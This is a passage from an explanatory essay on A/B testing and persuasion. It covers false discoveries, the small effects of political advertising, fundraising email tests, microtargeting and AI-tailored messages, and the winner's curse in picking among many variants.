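Chance can also produce a false winner, even when a company tests changes on its own website and the groups are properly random. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, by Ron Berman and Christophe Van den Bulte, examines 2,766 experiments from a commercial testing platform, with 4,964 measured effects. About 70% of the changes had no real effect. Among the results significant at the 5% level, between 18% and 25% were false discoveries, meaning that the change actually made no difference. At the looser 10% level, between 28% and 37% were. As in the earlier example of 1,000 ideas, these shares are high mainly because most changes do nothing, and much less because the tests were too small.

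Stopping a test early makes a false discovery more likely. The measured difference fluctuates as data come in, so someone who checks every day and stops at the first good result has many opportunities to get one by chance. In *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), Berman, Pekelis and colleagues estimate that about 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. In the tests stopped this way, the share of false discoveries rose from 33% to 40%. They estimate that a company loses 1.95% of lift with each false discovery, assuming it stops looking for a better option once it believes it has found a winner. That loss is larger than about three quarters of the lifts they observed.

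*False Discovery in A/B Testing* studied website experiments, which date from 2014 according to MarketerHire's *A/B Testing Tips from Wharton*, so the false discovery rate for advertisements today may be different. But advertisers also test many weak ideas and get noisy results, and on a platform with divergent delivery they can also get a false winner for reasons that no significance test will detect.

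### Why small effects can still pay

Advertising can be profitable even if it persuades very few people, because it costs so little per person. In Lewis and Rao's example, showing an advertisement once costs half a cent and each additional sale brings a profit of $30, so 167 additional buyers cover the $5,000 cost of reaching a million people. If a better variant persuades one person in 5,000 instead of one in 6,000, there are 200 additional buyers and the campaign earns a 20% return, even though the advertisement doesn't change what the other 4,999 people in every 5,000 buy.

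Advertising can also work well for some brands even when the average effect is weak. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off*, a trade-press response to the television study, points out that at least 11.2% of the 288 brands, or about 32, had a significant positive long-term return. If every brand had broken even, chance would produce about seven such results at the usual 5% threshold, so most of the 32 are probably real. The article adds that advertising may have benefits the study did not focus on, such as making customers less sensitive to price, which would let a brand charge more.

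It is harder for a company to know whether its own advertising is among the successes. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend vastly different amounts on advertising, which we would expect if few of them can measure their returns. A company that runs many campaigns and picks the one with the highest measured return will often pick one that scored well by chance, as an editor does when testing headlines. Only the largest advertisers can run experiments big enough to measure returns clearly.

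## How much do tested political messages change votes and donations?

Campaigns can't track individual votes the way shops track purchases, because the ballot is secret. US public records show only whether a person voted. Campaigns therefore test their advertisements in surveys that ask people how they intend to vote. They assume that the advertisement that does best in the survey will also do best on television and online.

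### What campaigns' own tests found

Campaigns usually keep these tests private. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) covers every test of a candidate video that US campaigns ran with one company, Swayable, during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive holds 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, with over 500,000 respondents. Because it is complete, campaigns could not leave out tests that failed. However, all the clients were Democratic or left-leaning, and four of the paper's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable. The other four did the analysis, though one of them had worked for the company in 2020.

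In each experiment, Swayable recruited people online and randomly assigned them to see one of the campaign's advertisements or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate from 0 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 100. An advertisement's persuasive effect is the difference in average rating between its viewers and the placebo group. The researchers found similar results when they converted the ratings into votes for or against the candidate.

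An advertisement typically had between 350 and 720 viewers, so the estimate for any one of them is noisy. To find out how much the advertisements really differed, the researchers used a meta-analysis, which in essence splits the variation in the measured effects into two parts:

variance of measured effects = τ² + variance due to chance

The second part can be calculated from the survey data, and subtracting it leaves τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. The table gives the results in percentage points. "Down-ballot" races are those below the presidency.

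| Races | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of true effects (τ) | 95% interval for the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.90 to 1.99 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.00 to 0.85 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 0.50 |

The 2018 average is the least certain of the three. In some of that year's surveys, people who saw the placebo were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis left those answers out.

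The standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was, on average, about half the mean effect (a ratio of 0.51), so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average persuades about 50% more people. This ratio averages results for vote choice and candidate favourability. For vote choice alone, it was about 0.6 in 2018 and 0.4 in 2020, so a good advertisement in the 2020 presidential race moved vote choice by about 1.2 points, compared with 0.8 for an average one.

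*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) found a similar average in earlier survey experiments, run during the 2016 presidential race. It tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Attack and promotional advertisements worked about equally well, and Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. The differences between advertisements were no larger than chance would produce. This is compatible with the Swayable archive, because each weekly experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 people, far too few to detect a spread of 0.3 points.

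### Why campaigns can't just follow the rules of persuasion

A campaign would not need to test its advertisements if it could tell in advance which ones would work. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants rate each video on features that academics and campaign consultants consider important, including its tone, who delivers the message, the emotion it tries to arouse, its use of facts and how expensive it looks. They then checked whether these features predicted the measured effects.

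The features of an advertisement mostly didn't predict how persuasive it was, and the exceptions changed from one election to the next. Out of 39 sets of comparisons, only one gave a statistically significant result in the same direction every time. In both 2020 contexts, "pushier" advertisements, which tell viewers more bluntly what to think, did more to improve opinions of the candidate but did not reliably do more to change vote choice. The assistants who rated the advertisements also often disagreed about which ones were pushy.

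*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives corrected figures, in which the main features together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. A campaign could hardly have used even the higher figure, because the features that predicted success in 2018 failed to predict it in 2020. One likely reason is that voters judge an advertisement against everything else they have heard. For example, praise for a candidate's experience may work differently after an opponent has spent a month attacking it.

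The success of an advertisement may still be predictable despite these results. For headlines, counting types of words barely predicted the winner, but a language model trained on past tests did much better. A model trained on whole advertisements might likewise detect features that a rating of "negative tone" misses, though it would still have to work in elections that differ from those in its training data.

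### How much a campaign should spend on testing

Testing takes money away from airtime, so Hewitt and colleagues simulated the trade-off for a typical campaign for the US Senate. They assumed that average advertising wins one net vote per $200, that producing an advertisement costs $15,000, and that each survey respondent costs $2.50. For each budget they tried different numbers of advertisements and respondents, and ran 10,000 simulated tests of each combination. In every run the campaign chose the advertisement with the highest measured effect, which chance might have inflated, and spent the rest of its budget showing it. The votes won are

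votes = (budget − cost of testing) / $200 × (1 + 0.51z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen advertisement's true effect exceeds the average.

A hypothetical campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing. If it instead spent $75,000 producing five advertisements and $45,000 testing them on 18,000 people, it would have $880,000 left for airtime, or 12% less. That would win 4,400 votes with an average advertisement, but about 6,640 with one that is a standard deviation better and therefore about 50% more effective.

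In the simulations, the best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on testing, including the cost of producing the advertisements. If the advertisements hardly differed, with a ratio of 0.01 instead of 0.51, the best plan was to spend nothing on testing. At a ratio of 1.01, it was to spend 13% to 17%.

Testing also increases the advantage of having more money. Finding a better advertisement costs the same however many times the campaign then shows it. The $120,000 test above takes 12% of a $1 million budget but 2.4% of a $5 million budget, so the richer campaign can afford to produce and test more advertisements. In the simulations, testing added 1,581 votes for the $1 million campaign and 15,197 for the $5 million campaign, nearly ten times the gain for five times the budget. With testing, the smaller campaign paid about $152 per vote and the larger one about $124.

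The $200 figure comes from research on television advertising by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* reports that they concede "significant limitations" in what anyone knows about how this advertising affects elections. If the true cost per vote were $400, testing would add half as many votes, but the best share of the budget to spend on testing would stay the same.

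A more important assumption is that all effects shrink in the same proportion between the survey and the real world, so that an advertisement 50% better than average in the survey is also 50% better on television. The researchers' conversion shrinks effects about a hundredfold, from 1.51 points in a survey to about 0.015 points in the field. Campaigns that test in surveys rely on the same assumption, and Hewitt and colleagues know of no study that has checked it. As indirect support, they note that in other research the messages that persuaded best in surveys also tended to have the largest effects on behaviour. Advertisements about policy that did well in a first test also tended to do well when researchers retested them six months later.

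### How widely campaigns test

Swayable tested advertisements for Democrats in 6 of the 30 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of the 36 in 2022. It also tested advertisements in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. Several other companies offer the same service, so these figures are a minimum for the number of races with tested advertisements. No public source covers the whole industry.

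The only evidence for 2025 comes from Swayable itself. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, an article on the company's website, Packer states that Swayable ran tests that year for the "overwhelming majority" of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. The claim is plausible given the earlier growth, though it presumably refers to campaigns on one side of politics.

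Packer also reports that the best 10% of advertisements on any issue, even a difficult one, are persuasive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because picking the best of many small tests inflates the measured effect, as it does with winning headlines.

### What happens with real voters

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will contact, then measure the outcome using a separate survey or official records. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier studies, mostly field experiments but including a few natural experiments, with nine field experiments of their own. Most of the studies covered mail, phone calls and home visits, and a few covered television and online advertising.

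Their best estimate of the effect on candidate choice in a general election is zero. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of election day moved votes by an average of 0.13 points, or about one voter in 800, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. They found larger effects where voters can't rely on party labels. The average was 3.2 points in ballot measure campaigns and 4.5 points in primaries, although the interval for primaries was wide and included zero.

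The apparent gains from early contact can fade. In August 2016, canvassers in Ohio visited voters on behalf of the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and a survey soon afterwards found a gain of roughly six points. By election day, the estimated gain among the same voters was zero, with a standard error of about three points. The effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, faded within a week. Only a few studies followed voters for long enough to show decay, and their later estimates are imprecise, but they all suggest that the effects fade.

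Most of these experiments varied a single contact, such as one mailer or one conversation. A prominent pollster compared this to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) addressed this objection in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, which tested many more advertisements per voter. Acronym, a left-leaning organization with its own programme for testing advertisements, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It withheld the advertisements from a randomly chosen control group. The average voter in the treatment group was due to see 754 advertisements, at a cost of $4.46 per voter.

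The campaign changed turnout by an average of −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, a small difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*. With a different statistical method, they found larger and statistically significant average effects, so the exact size depends partly on the analysis.

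Aggarwal and colleagues could not observe how people voted, so the advertisements could still have changed some votes. But their experiment makes it hard to believe that a small online campaign could swing a presidential election through turnout alone. They apply this reasoning to the $150,000 that Russia spent on Facebook advertisements in 2016.

Average effects can also hide effects on the people an advertiser targets. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* makes this objection to much of the research on social media.

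In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) measured vote choice by self-report. Working with Meta, they replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with other advertisements for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. In the control group, the average Facebook user saw 23 political advertisements a week. Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on vote choice, turnout, opinions of Trump, political knowledge or polarization.

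One reason may be that few of these advertisements tried to change anyone's mind. Most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and only 26% of those that Facebook users saw aimed to persuade. Most people have also already decided by the last six weeks of a presidential race.

### Why a null result can still leave room for profit

These null results are consistent with one vote per $200, because even very large experiments can't detect an effect that small. The Facebook advertisements cost about $25 per thousand showings, so at $200 per vote, an advertiser would gain about 0.13 votes per thousand. Allcott and colleagues estimated 0.35 votes per thousand, with a standard error of 0.20. Their estimate is more precise than most earlier ones. They calculate a standard error of about 8 votes per thousand for a field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), which compared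 Democratic vote share across precincts and also found little effect.

The results of Allcott and colleagues rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000. At the assumed $200 per vote, $1,000 would win five votes, and a tested advertisement that is 50% better would win seven or eight. An experiment with a margin of error of about 15 votes could not tell the two apart. Retailers have the same problem when measuring the return on advertising. The extra votes from testing are therefore inferred from surveys, and these field experiments are too small to confirm or refute that inference.

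### Why effects shrink outside the survey

Survey respondents have agreed to watch the video and have little else to look at, while people at home can skip it, scroll past it or leave the room. A survey also measures the effect within minutes, before it can fade. Some respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

Competition reduces the effect further. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already heard most of what an advertisement could tell them from the news and both campaigns. Most people then choose by party label. This would explain why the same canvassing that appeared to work in Ohio in August did not work for the Senate candidate in October.

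Several moderate losses can together greatly reduce a message's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in five pays attention to an advertisement, that a fifth of its effect lasts until election day, and that opposing messages cancel three quarters of what remains. The final effect is then a hundredth of what the survey measured, which matches the conversion used in the Senate simulations.

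The losses may differ between advertisements. One that scores well in a survey because it explains a policy in detail may lose most of its phone audience in the first three seconds, while a cruder one keeps its viewers. The advertisement that scored higher in the survey could then be less effective in a real campaign.

### Donations

Fundraising is easier to test than persuasion. A campaign can measure within hours how much money each version of an email raises from its supporters, so it doesn't have to guess from survey answers how people will behave.

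Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made the method famous. Its director of analytics, Dan Siroker, described one test in *How Obama Raised $60 Million by Running a Simple Experiment* (2010). The campaign combined four sign-up buttons with six images and videos and showed the 24 resulting pages at random to about 310,000 visitors to its website. On the original page, 8.26% of visitors signed up for emails. On the most successful page, which had a family photograph and a "Learn More" button, 11.6% did, a relative increase of about 40%. Every video did worse than every still image, although staff had favoured one of the videos.

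With about 13,000 visitors per page, luck can't explain a difference that large. The $60 million estimate is much less certain. Siroker estimated that the better page brought in 2.88 million additional email addresses over the campaign and multiplied that number by $21, the average donation per address. But people who signed up only because of the better page were probably less committed than those who would have signed up anyway. Even if they gave only a fifth as much, changing the photograph and button would have raised about $12 million.

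By 2012 the Obama campaign was testing email subject lines and body text on small groups of subscribers before sending the best version to everyone else. Joshua Green reported in *The Science Behind Those Obama Campaign E-Mails* (2012) that one email with the subject line "I will be outspent" raised over $2.5 million. The campaign's tests suggested that the weakest alternative would have raised about $400,000. Staff were bad at predicting which versions would do best, and tricks such as ugly yellow highlighting worked only for a while.

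The difference between versions of a fundraising email is far larger than in any test of persuasion, probably because the recipients already support the candidate and only have to decide whether to give now. So a supporter who gives in response to Tuesday's email may have given on Friday anyway, which a test that counts donations per email can't detect. Measuring the effect on total giving would require an experiment that follows each person's donations over weeks or months.

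Allcott and colleagues used official contribution records to measure how political advertising on social media affects donations. Requests for donations made up 46% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, yet removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on how much people gave. This estimate is also imprecise. For every $1,000 of presidential advertising, the change in contributions could be anywhere from a loss of $833 to a gain of $2,208, so it is unclear whether the advertisements raised enough to cover their cost.

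Judging each email by the responses it gets also favors emails that pressure readers. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), Mathur, Wang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. They looked for six tactics that push people to open a message. Three are outright deceptive, such as formatting the sender's name so that the email looks like part of an ongoing conversation. The typical active sender used these three in about 5% of its emails and the others, which include sensational clickbait, in about 37%. The researchers also compared emails sent to addresses in different places and found that senders were refining these tactics through A/B tests.

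The study did not observe donations, so it can't show how much money the pressure raised. Senders who kept testing such tactics presumably saw more people open their emails. A comparison of subject lines doesn't measure whether those people later gave less, unsubscribed or stopped trusting the campaign.

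## How much does tailoring messages to audience segments add?

The advertisement that works best on the average voter or shopper may not work best on everyone. Many senders therefore divide their audience into segments, groups of people who share traits or behaviour, and send each segment its own version of a message. Microtargeting uses data about people to choose messages for narrow segments or individuals. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from about 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements for the 2016 US presidential election. It is still unclear whether those advertisements changed any votes.

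### Three practices called targeting

The simplest kind of targeting is choosing whom to reach. A pram shop might advertise only to new parents, who all see the same advertisement. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites marketing research in which targeted campaigns consistently did much better than broad ones. Such results don't show that tailoring works, because even an unchanged message does better among interested people.

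Tailoring means choosing which message each segment gets. The pram shop might show first-time parents the results of a safety test and show parents of twins a double pram.

A delivery algorithm can also form the segments itself, so nobody has to define them. Netflix's artwork software does this. Advertising platforms do too, even when the advertiser only wants to compare two advertisements, as the American Marketing Association explains in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025).

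### When tailoring can help

Tailoring can beat a single message only if the best message differs between segments. Suppose a campaign for a housing policy has two messages, and half of its audience rents and half owns their homes. The invented figures below are persuasive effects in percentage points.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Whole audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Message B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
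| Best message for each segment | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

The gain from tailoring is

gain = average effect of each segment's best message − average effect of the best single message

which here is 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points, or 17% more than message A achieves alone. If message B moved homeowners by only 1 point, message A would be best for both segments and tailoring would add nothing. Renters would still respond to A twice as strongly as homeowners, so the campaign might do well to reach renters first, but it would have no reason to write them a separate message.

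The estimated benefit of tailoring depends heavily on the comparison. If the campaign sent every segment the wrong message, the average effect would be 2 points. Correct matching is 75% better than that, but only 17% better than sending everyone message A, which is the relevant comparison for a campaign deciding whether to tailor.

The campaign also has to find out which message suits which segment. Suppose that 4,000 people see each message in a survey, half of them homeowners, and that about half of the respondents support the policy. Among homeowners, the measured difference between the messages has a standard error of

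√(2 × 0.25 / 2,000) = 1.6 percentage points

The true difference is only 1 point, so the test will pick the wrong message for homeowners about 26% of the time. If the campaign splits homeowners further by age, sex and party into eight equal groups, each group has 250 viewers per message and the standard error rises to 4.5 points. If message B is still better by 1 point in every group, the test will pick the wrong message for any given group about 41% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Pooling information from similar groups in a statistical model can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

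It is also unclear how often the best message differs between segments. In the 2016 experiments by Coppock and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans responded about equally to the same advertisements. Salvi and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that researchers have questioned microtargeting for this reason, although most scholars agree that it can persuade.

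### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known field tests of tailoring. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had "liked" but not by personality, so the researchers used likes in place of personality. From a database of users' likes and personality test scores, they identified likes typical of introverts, such as the television series *Stargate*, and of extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh".

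A campaign for a British beauty retailer used some advertisements written for introverted women and others written for extraverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. It reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. The table gives purchases per million people reached, calculated from the published counts.

| Audience | Introverted advertisements | Extraverted advertisements |
|---|---|---|
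| Introverts | 159 | 81 |
| Extraverts | 114 | 144 |

People who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one. Matching made no difference to clicks, so an advertiser who judged the campaign by click-through rate would have missed the effect.

But the retailer could have shown everyone the introverted advertisements, which did better overall. That would have brought about 136 purchases per million people, compared with 151 from matching. Matching gains about 11% over the best single approach, and the gain comes entirely from extraverts. The extraverted advertisements brought 117 purchases from one group of extraverts, and the introverted advertisements brought 90 from a slightly smaller group. If both worked equally well on extraverts, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in eleven.

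In the next experiment, which promoted a crossword app, matching had no advantage over the best single advertisement. The researchers wrote one version for people high in openness to experience (a liking for novelty) and another for people low in it. Matching raised installations by 31% compared with mismatching, but the low-openness version did better in both groups. Among people low in openness, its installation rate was 0.96%, compared with 0.41% for the other version. Among people high in openness, it was slightly ahead, at 0.54% to 0.48%.

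In the last experiment, the researchers rewrote an advertisement for a puzzle game whose audience was mostly introverted. The company's version promised "intense action", while theirs began "Phew! Hard day?" and suggested winding down with a puzzle. The new version raised the installation rate by about 15%. The experiment compared the two versions on only one audience, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from matching that audience's personality and how much from a more appealing text. However, the researchers offer further evidence that general appeal was not the whole explanation.

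Eckles, Gordon and Johnson argued in 2018 that these experiments were subject to divergent delivery, meaning that Facebook's algorithm may have shown the matching advertisements to people who were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. In the original paper, they had also controlled for age, and the effects on purchases and installations remained.

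The objection still seems strong, because an algorithm that looks for likely buyers separately for each combination of advertisement and audience could produce almost any pattern of results. Delivery was also uneven in the crossword experiment, where the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people low in openness and the mismatched one only 8,926. The two groups may still have been equally interested in crosswords, but random assignment would have removed the doubt.

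### Choosing among tested political advertisements

Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared tailoring with the right alternative, the single advertisement that had tested best. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first showed video advertisements to randomly chosen groups in a survey of more than 23,000 people. Some videos promoted the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and others a universal basic income. They then trained a machine learning model on the responses to predict which video would work best on each kind of person.

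In a new survey of more than 5,000 people, some respondents saw the video that had done best overall, some saw a video picked at random, and some saw the one the model chose for them using one to four of their characteristics, such as party, age or moral values. A control group received only basic information about the policy.

Tailoring videos to one audience characteristic was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single video. Tailoring to more characteristics did not increase the gain. The gain varied substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

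This is the strongest evidence that tailoring can help, because the researchers assigned people at random and compared tailoring with the best single video, which is a demanding test. But 70% is a relative figure. If the best single video raised support by 3 points, tailoring would raise it by about 5, and both effects would probably shrink outside the survey. A campaign that tests in surveys might reasonably prepare separate advertisements for Democrats and Republicans, but these results give it little reason to buy detailed profiles of individual voters.

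### When a language model writes the tailored message

Tappin and colleagues could choose only among existing videos, but a language model can write a new message for each person at almost no cost. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a website that did this with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best public model at the time. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions.

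Most participants read an argument that GPT-4 had based on one to nine of their own attributes. Some read an argument written for a person with different attributes, and others read one that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, with instructions only to be as persuasive as possible. A control group read nothing. The table gives the persuasive effects in percentage points.

| Issue | No tailoring | Correct tailoring | Wrong tailoring |
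|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Overall, correctly tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than untailored ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. For messages about China and NATO, they were significantly less persuasive. Messages based on nine attributes worked no better than messages based on one. Incorrect tailoring halved the average effect, so GPT-4 was evidently using the data, but tailoring could make messages less persuasive more easily than it could make them more persuasive.

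Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe. Or it may have written to a stereotype, assuming, for example, that all Democrats hold the most common Democratic opinion. A newer model might avoid the last two problems, but tailoring still won't help if the best argument is the same for everyone.

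Other studies that measured opinions had similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but they found no evidence that microtargeted messages did better than a single generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues later found only a small effect of personalization in a much larger study of chatbots.

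The results are more favourable in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), by Matz, Teeny and colleagues. They had ChatGPT match messages to people's psychological profiles. Across seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, the personalized messages were significantly more influential than the non-personalized ones.

Salvi and colleagues had participants debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent received basic personal data about the participant. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reports that without the data, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human, and with it, significantly more persuasive. Both comparisons are with human debaters, so they give only an indirect measure of how much the data helped GPT-4. A debate also gives the model its opponent's replies, which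 aren't available when writing a single message.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested tailoring with real donations. Participants each received a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post, written by a person or by GPT-4.5. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with different traits.

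In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts brought in no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts each received 13.7% of the bonus on average, and generic ones 11.1%. That is 23% more, but the difference is about a quarter of a cent. Some of that money may also have been diverted from the other charities on the same page, whereas a real appeal usually has to persuade people to give at all.

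The AI-written posts were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why tailoring helped only in the second. The human-written posts came from behavioural science students writing for all kinds of readers in the first experiment, and from ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves in the second. This change may have improved the human tailoring, but the difference between the experiments could also be due to chance.

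### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare tailored messages with different alternatives. The effect of personality matching seems large when the alternative is a mismatched advertisement, but in the field tests by Matz and colleagues, most or all of the advantage disappears against the best single advertisement. A generic message is a fairer comparison, but only if it was written to be persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts asked GPT-4 for the most persuasive argument it could write, which left less room for tailoring to improve on it.

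Another cause is that some researchers measure persuasion and others measure how persuasive people think a message is. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) reviewed early research on language models. People rated AI-written messages that suited their personality as more persuasive, but none of the three studies that measured attitudes found a significant gain from tailoring.

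Small differences in ratings can produce dramatic estimates of how many people tailoring would persuade. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024) found small but consistent advantages for political advertisements that suited the reader's personality. It counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of a five-point scale, and calculated that tailoring would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. The paper noted that shifts of this size can decide elections, but someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their vote. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon et al., 2025) found that personality-tailored advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

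People don't always rate tailored messages higher, though. In the second donation experiment, they rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but tailored posts as a whole raised more money.

The type of data also matters. Personality may be a better guide than age or religion to the style of message a person likes, which could help explain why the psychological studies are more favourable to tailoring. Whether the sender has data on responses probably matters more. Tappin and colleagues had data on how thousands of people with particular traits had reacted to each video, while GPT-4 had to infer from a list of traits alone which argument would suit them.

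### What richer data might change

A chatbot could learn much more about a person than any of these researchers knew. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that a language model can ask people questions, store the answers, and draw on their writing style and past conversations. A chat history might contain the actual reason for someone's opinion. If a man has told a chatbot that he opposes a carbon tax because he drives 60 miles to work, that is a far better clue than his age or party.

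Jones and Bergen also discuss an experiment in which chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers attributed this partly to the chatbots' knowledge of the obscure versions of the theories that people believed. This suggests that tailoring messages to a person's reasons for a belief may work better than tailoring them to the person's traits, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of tailoring from the effects of good evidence or conversation itself.

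Detailed profiles are also easier to get wrong. In the housing example, correct tailoring has an effect of 3.5 points, wrong tailoring 2 points, and message A alone 3 points, so tailoring beats the single message only if the campaign classifies more than two thirds of people correctly. Clues also go out of date. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking *Game of Thrones* may have been a good sign of introversion in 2011 and a poorer one once everybody watched it. *Overwhelming targeting options* reports that when Apple restricted the tracking of iPhone users, the loss of data quality lowered click-through rates more in narrow segments than in broad ones.

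A sender also can't learn from richer profiles which messages work. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a platform selling products can learn this from its sales and keep improving its targeting, but a campaign can't see how people vote. Chat histories would therefore help a seller more than a campaign, unless people also told the chatbot when they changed their minds.

None of these experiments gave a model a person's chat history or followed the same people through months of tailored messages. None randomly assigned people to receive either AI-tailored messages or the single message that had tested best, and then recorded what they bought or whether they voted.

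## How much can unlimited variants add when testing them is costly?

Generative AI has made variants almost free, but testing them still takes people, and each extra variant leaves fewer people to test the others on. Lee, Samson and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, conclude in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) that the bottleneck in advertising has moved from writing variants to evaluating them. A short formula shows how much a larger pool of variants adds at a given quality of measurement.

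### The expected effect of a winner

Suppose the true persuasive effects of the variants follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. A test measures each effect with a random error, which follows its own normal distribution with standard deviation s. The measured effects therefore vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²).

The sender tests n variants and picks the one with the highest measured effect. Let c(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. On average, the winner's measured effect is then

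μ + √(τ² + s²) × c(n)

Part of the winner's lead over the average is luck. Real differences between variants account for a share τ² / (τ² + s²) of the variance in the measured effects, and with bell curves the same share of a variant's measured lead is real on average. Multiplying the winner's lead by this share gives

expected true effect = μ + τρc(n), where ρ = τ / √(τ² + s²)

Here ρ is the correlation between measured and true effects. It equals 1 if the test has no measurement error and approaches 0 as the error becomes much larger than the real differences.

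With perfect measurement, the gain depends only on τ, μ and the number of variants. In the campaign tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, τ was about 0.51 times μ. At that ratio, the best of 5 variants is about 1.6 times as persuasive as the average one, the best of 50 about 2.15 times, and the best of 1,000 about 2.65 times. Going from 50 to 1,000 variants takes twenty times as many drafts but adds only half of an average variant's effect, because values far above the average of a bell curve quickly become rare.

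### The winner's curse

The gap between the winner's measured effect and its true effect is known as the winner's curse. Subtracting one expression from the other gives its expected size:

s² / √(τ² + s²) × c(n)

The gap grows with the measurement error and with the number of variants. A sender who tests more variants on the same audience will therefore report a larger gain for the winner, even if the variants are no better than before. The gap can be very large in small tests. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if rounded corners truly raised click-through by 2%, statistically significant gains in a test as small as the 919-visit study would overstate the true gain by a factor of about 28 on average.

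A sender can correct for the curse by shrinking each result toward the average:

best estimate = μ + ρ² × (measured effect − μ)

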